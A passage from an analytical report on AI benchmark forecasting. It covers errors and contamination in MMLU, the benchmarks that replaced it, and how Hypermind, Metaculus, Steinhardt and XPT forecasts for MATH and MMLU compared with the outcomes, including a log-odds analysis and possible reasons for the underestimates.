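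The estimate is uncertain. Three annotators who judged the same questions agreed perfectly on which formal logic questions were faulty, but their agreement on virology was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These errors limit even a perfect answerer's score. If e is the share of faulty questions and m is the share of those on which the answerer matches the key, a perfect answerer scores 1 − e(1 − m). The table below shows this maximum for different values of m, with e at 6.49%. The last column gives the accuracy o3 would need on sound questions to score 93.3% overall, if it matched faulty keys at the same rate.

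| Matches with faulty keys (m) | Highest possible score | o3's accuracy on sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.5% | 99.8% |
| 25% | 95.1% | 98.0% |
| 35% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 96.8% | 96.3% |

The first row would mean that o3 was almost perfect, but m is unlikely to be zero. The virology results allow a rough estimate of m. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on virology overall and 91% on the sound questions, which were 43% of the total. The sound questions therefore contributed 0.43 × 91, or 39 points. The other 21 points came from the faulty 57%, so the model matched about 37% of the faulty keys. The same calculation for the ten models that Gema and colleagues compared gives values between 28% and 40%.

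If those values hold for the other subjects, the ceiling is about 95% to 96%, and o3 was two or three points below it. The ceiling could be higher, since virology has unusually many answer keys that are plainly wrong. In subjects where the main fault is vague questions, a good answerer will guess the intended answer more often.

The errors also change rankings. In virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th on all the questions but tied for first on those without errors. A lead of a point or less near the top of MMLU may therefore come from how models handle flawed questions.

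### Contamination

One way to detect contamination is to check whether models succeed on faulty questions, where knowledge should not help. Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, and suggested that the models might have memorised the answer key. The evidence from law is weak because many of those questions count as faulty only for failing to mention that they concern American law, so a model that assumes American law will match the key without having seen it.

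Deng and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2023. They hid one wrong option in each MMLU question and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced the missing option exactly 57% of the time. Knowing the subject helps little in guessing which wrong answer an examiner wrote, so GPT-4 had very probably seen many of the questions.

Microsoft researchers tried to measure the effect of leakage on scores with MMLU-CF, published in December 2024. They collected 20,000 new questions, reworded them, shuffled the options and sometimes replaced an option with "None of the other choices". They released half the questions and kept the other half private as a test set. If models later do better on the public half than on the private half, that will be a sign of leakage.

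GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the private half with five examples, about 14 to 15 points below its MMLU scores. If the whole gap came from leakage, GPT-4o would have had to memorise more than half of MMLU's answers. But the new questions are also harder in at least one respect. In the earlier example about a maximum rent, a student who vaguely remembers that rent controls cause shortages will pick "a shortage of flats". If "None of the other choices" replaces that option, the student has to be sure that each of the other three is wrong. We therefore can't tell from MMLU-CF how much of the gap came from leakage and how much from difficulty. A better experiment would make the same changes to old and new questions and compare how far the scores drop.

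A model probably still qualifies if MMLU questions got into its training data by accident, since the rule bars only training "specifically" on MMLU data. Hendrycks and colleagues took the questions from freely available websites, so a model can learn them from the original pages even if MMLU itself isn't in its training data. Google searched Gemini's training data for test questions and removed any it found, but other developers may have been less careful.

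Deliberate training on the websites behind a benchmark is harder to judge. Google tried this with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% in the standard test. After a hundred extra training steps on web pages matching HellaSwag's training set, it scored 96.0%, even with fewer examples in its prompt. Doing the same for MMLU would break the spirit of the contest's rule but arguably not its wording, and outsiders couldn't detect it.

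### What replaced MMLU

By 2026 the leading laboratories had mostly stopped reporting the original MMLU when they launched a model, although developers of open models still use it to compare systems early in training. OpenAI stopped adding new models to its repository in July 2025, and by then Google and Anthropic had turned to multilingual versions of the test. For harder questions, laboratories use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists wrote after models passed 90% on MMLU. MMLU-Pro, a revised version with up to ten options per question, is also common, but Gema and colleagues found that it contains some of the original's errors.

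## How far the forecasts were from the outcomes

The Hypermind crowd's August 2021 forecasts for MATH were too low by about 60 percentage points for June 2024 and 47 for June 2025. The Metaculus medians of July 2022 were much closer, 8 to 11 points low on MATH and at most 4 points low on MMLU.

### The medians and the outcomes

The table below compares the median forecasts with the reconstructed outcomes. The last row gives the lowest score a strict judge could have defended for each date. The "domain experts" are AI specialists who took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 competition on AI progress and global risks. A dash means searches found no figure.

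| Forecaster | Date of forecast | MATH 2024 | MATH 2025 | MMLU 2024 | MMLU 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd | August 2021 | 31% | 52% | – | – |
| Metaculus users | July 2022 | 83% | 88% | 88% | 93% |
| Steinhardt | 2022 | 80.7% | – | – | – |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 80% | – | – | – |
| Metaculus users | August 2023 | 88.9% | – | 90.2% | – |
| **Outcome (reconstructed)** | | 91.1% | 98.8% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
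| **Lowest defensible outcome** | | 80.6% | 91.8% | 88.7% | 92.3% |

Steinhardt charted the crowd's 2021 median forecasts for MMLU, but the only exact figure found is 57.1%, for June 2022. The crowd's forecasts for later dates were very probably too low as well. To be right about 2024, it would have had to forecast a rise of at least 31 points over the next two years. Yet in July 2022, when Chinchilla's 67.5% was already public, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was only 72.5%. The only other median found from Hypermind's 2022 round is 64.1% for MATH, also for June 2023.

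In 2021 Steinhardt extended the crowd's MATH forecasts beyond the contest and got about 80% by 2028, which seemed "wild" to him. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 80% in May 2024, even counting only one answer per problem.

### How the verdict depends on the resolution

The 2021 crowd's MATH forecasts were too low under every reading of the rules, by at least about 50 points for 2024 and 40 for 2025. The 2022 forecasts for June 2024, however, were close to the lower of Gemini's two scores.

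If a system may choose among many solutions, the outcome is 91.1%, so Metaculus's forecast of 83% was 8.1 points too low and Steinhardt's forecast of 80.7% was 10.4 points too low. If it may give only one answer per problem, the outcome is 80.6%, so Metaculus was 2.4 points too high and Steinhardt was 0.1 points too high. GPT-4 reached 84.3% using code and voting, and if that score were the outcome, Metaculus would have been 1.3 points too low.

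The 91.1% figure is the fairer one to compare the forecasts with, because Minerva's majority-voting score had already been counted when the 2022 forecasters made their predictions. Judging the case would have been awkward for Steinhardt, whose own forecast would have been almost perfect under a strict ruling and ten points off under a lenient one.

Even if the outcome is taken to be 91.1%, the 2022 forecasts for MATH were not bad. Their medians were too low, but 91.1% was below the 95th percentile of both Steinhardt's forecast for June 2024 (97.5%) and the XPT experts' forecast (95%). The Hypermind crowd's range for 2025 was about 40% to 60%, far from any of the candidate outcomes.

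The choice of outcome matters less for the other dates. Metaculus's forecast of 88% for MATH in 2025 was 10.8 points too low, or 3.8 if only scores on the full test set count. Its 88% for MMLU in 2024 was between 0.7 and 3.7 points too low. Its 93% for MMLU in 2025, made three years ahead, was either 0.3 points too low or 0.7 too high. This was the closest forecast in the table, though errors in MMLU's answer key meant that the outcome could hardly have been much above 95%. Steinhardt had put an exclamation mark after the 93% in 2022 because it implied that one model would match specialists across a wide variety of written exams.

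### Errors near a ceiling

Forecast errors measured in percentage points look smaller than they are when accuracy is near 100%. A model that improves from 52% to 62% gets rid of about a fifth of its wrong answers, while one that improves from 88% to 98% gets rid of five-sixths.

Log-odds correct for this. If p is the share of problems a system solves, p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers per wrong answer, and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%. The MATH score was 6.9% in 2021, which gives log-odds of ln(0.069/0.931) = −2.60. The crowd expected 52% by June 2025, which gives ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08. The best scores in mid-2025 were about 98%, which gives ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89.

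On this scale, the crowd therefore expected a rise of 2.68, about 41% of the actual rise of 6.49. In percentage points, it seems to have foreseen about half of the rise, 45 points out of 91.

The two scales also disagree about which year was worse. The next table uses the crowd's original medians from 2021 for all four dates.

| June | Crowd median | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
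|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 | 1.94 |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 | 2.15 |
| 2024 | 31% | 91.1% | 60.1 | 3.13 |
| 2025 | 52% | 98% | 46.0 | 3.81 |

The forecast for 2025 missed by fewer percentage points than the one for 2024 because actual scores were already near the maximum while the forecasts kept rising. The crowd had not become any better at forecasting four years ahead. Measured in log-odds, the error grew every year, as one would expect of forecasts that start from the same mistake.

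Log-odds exaggerate small differences near 100%. Going from 98% to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 98.8% takes four more correct answers on MATH-500 and adds 0.52 to the log-odds. If the outcome for 2025 were 91.8%, the best score reported on the full test set, the error would fall to 2.34, less than the error for 2024. So the pattern in the last column holds only if MATH-500 scores count as outcomes.

### Why late forecasts look accurate

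Forecasts made shortly before a deadline look very accurate. On Barnett's separate question about MATH, the last median forecast was a quarter of a percentage point above the result of 94.8%. On MMLU, the last median forecast on Metaculus was 86.61%, and the result was 86.4%.

Neither forecast required much foresight, because both scores had been public for more than three months before the deadlines. Forecasters only had to guess whether anyone would break the record in the time left. A record cannot fall, so after DeepSeek reported 97.3% in January 2025, the June figure had to be between 97.3% and 100%. A forecaster who knew nothing else could have predicted the midpoint, 98.65%, and missed by at most 1.35 points.

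Proper scoring rules reward this too. Under a common one, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the outcome. Someone who spreads probability evenly from 0% to 100% has a density of 0.01 per percentage point. Someone who spreads it evenly from 97.3% to 100% has a density of 0.37 and scores 3.6 higher, only because they read DeepSeek's paper. These scores can still rank people who answered the same question at the same time, but they aren't evidence that forecasters understood AI better in 2025 than in 2021.

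When scores are this close to 100%, a forecast can be poor even if it misses by only a few points. The median forecast that Metaculus recorded for MATH in June 2025 was 96.8%, 2 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but it implied 3.2 wrong answers per hundred problems, while Gemini gave 1.2.

A close forecast is more informative when a benchmark's score could still change a lot. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes on five such benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2% when the survey began, the median forecast was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 24% while the forecasts were coming in, which makes that accuracy less impressive. The median forecast was too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks (62%, against an outcome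 of 82%) and too high on a set of programming tasks (88%, against 80.9%). These forecasters erred in both directions, unlike the 2021 crowd on MATH and MMLU. They were also forecasting only about a year ahead.

### The tournament of 2022

The XPT was a second test of forecasts on the same two benchmarks, made by different people with better information. Between June and October 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records on earlier questions) made forecasts, debated them and revised them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to what then happened.

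| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The tournament asked for MATH and MMLU scores in 2024, but the institute's summary doesn't give the exact date or the scores it used. The date matters for MATH because the record rose from 91.1% in June to 96.4% in December. The experts' 95th percentile was 95%, so they should have given less than a 5% chance to a score of 96.4% or higher. The summary's figure of 21.4% fits a June outcome better, if it means the chance they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. The summary doesn't define the figure, and averaging individual forecasts can produce a different number from the group's median distribution.

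The superforecasters' initial MATH forecasts were much worse than their final ones, which were higher but still too low. Their initial 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored by the time the tournament was under way. Steinhardt thought some of the superforecasters may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better because they had heard of Minerva. One participant later cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

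Across all 38 resolved questions, however, domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but it removed 0.01 million. Experts also expected faster progress in AI than superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate. Their better results on MATH and MMLU may therefore partly reflect optimism about their own field as well as knowledge of it.

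### Why the forecasts were too low

Small prizes are the simplest explanation for the errors on MATH and MMLU, but the same people, for the same money, did fairly well on the contest's two vision benchmarks in 2022. They predicted 73.0% on video recognition, where the result was 75.3%, and 70.4% on altered images, where it was 66.6%. Total prizes rose from $3,000 for the 2022 round to $12,000 for 2025. The first round averaged only $500 per question for the whole crowd, and few people would spend a weekend reading machine-learning papers for that. Carelessness should have hurt the vision forecasts too, although slower progress made them easier.

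A better-paid forecast also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt paid a group called Samotsvety around $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026, half of what all of Hypermind's forecasters together could win on MATH over four years. Samotsvety put the chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026 at only about 25%. Google reached that score in June 2022.

Hypermind's interface made the forecasts somewhat worse. It capped their width, and one participant recalled that it also displayed current scores, which may have lowered uninformed forecasters' predictions. The prize pool discouraged people from sharing their reasoning, since one forecaster's gain was another's loss. The crowd forecast may also have included old forecasts that nobody had updated. The cap explains the crowd's overconfidence better than its low median. For 2025 the crowd's range reached 8 points above its median and would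 have had to reach almost six times as far to include 98.8%. Samotsvety used different software without this cap. Eli Lifland thought that even a more flexible interface would probably not have saved Lifland's MATH forecast for 2022.

Lifland's case is also evidence that the forecasters were not simply unskilled. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland reports ranking first on the overall leaderboard of INFER, another forecasting site, where Lifland's team, Samotsvety, won the first two seasons. Lifland nevertheless predicted slower progress on both MATH and MMLU than the Hypermind crowd did. Lifland's miss and Samotsvety's are not fully independent evidence, because Lifland belonged to the team.

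A more plausible version of this objection is that the forecasters knew too little about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) supports it, concluding from Steinhardt's reviews that machine-learning researchers improved by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The XPT results also support it. But knowledge of the field had not helped in 2021, when Steinhardt expected less progress than the crowd did and believed that most colleagues would have expected even less. The generalists did not always do worse in the second year, either. For June 2023, Hypermind's median on MATH was 5.5 points too low and Steinhardt's 73% was 3.4 points too high, but Steinhardt judged Hypermind's forecast better because its distribution was narrower.

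Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend on training runs. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper pointed out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that both XPT groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra expected a run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Some participants had argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years and that faster growth could not last. The experts began with higher estimates and lowered them after discussion.

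Spending is a weaker explanation for the 2021 crowd's error on MATH. On one of the contest's computing questions, the crowd seemed more confident than Lifland that the computing power used in the largest experiments would keep doubling about every three and a half months. It apparently expected fast growth in computing but little progress on MATH. The crowd had some reason for this pessimism, because "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that better algorithms would be necessary.

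Better methods arrived sooner than expected. Steinhardt attributed 11 of the about 18 points gained in the year after Minerva to a larger model with more and better-planned training, and most of the rest to fine-tuning. These are guesses, but if they are roughly right, improvements in technique, including Minerva's use of majority voting, produced a large share of the progress. Such improvements are hard to predict from budgets.

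Most of the crowd's error for 2024 seems to come from missing that first jump. In July 2022, days after Minerva, Metaculus users forecast a MATH score of 83% for June 2024, 52 points above Hypermind's 2021 median and only 8 below the outcome. They were a different crowd, but Hypermind's median for June 2023 also tripled after Minerva.

One reader of Steinhardt's first review argued that forecasters should have allowed for such a jump. Very few models had been tested on MATH by 2021, so the 6.9% score was weak evidence of what a serious effort could achieve. Scores on LAMBADA, an older test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. The argument supports a much wider distribution better than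 a much higher median, because one precedent cannot show how often scores on new benchmarks rise that fast.
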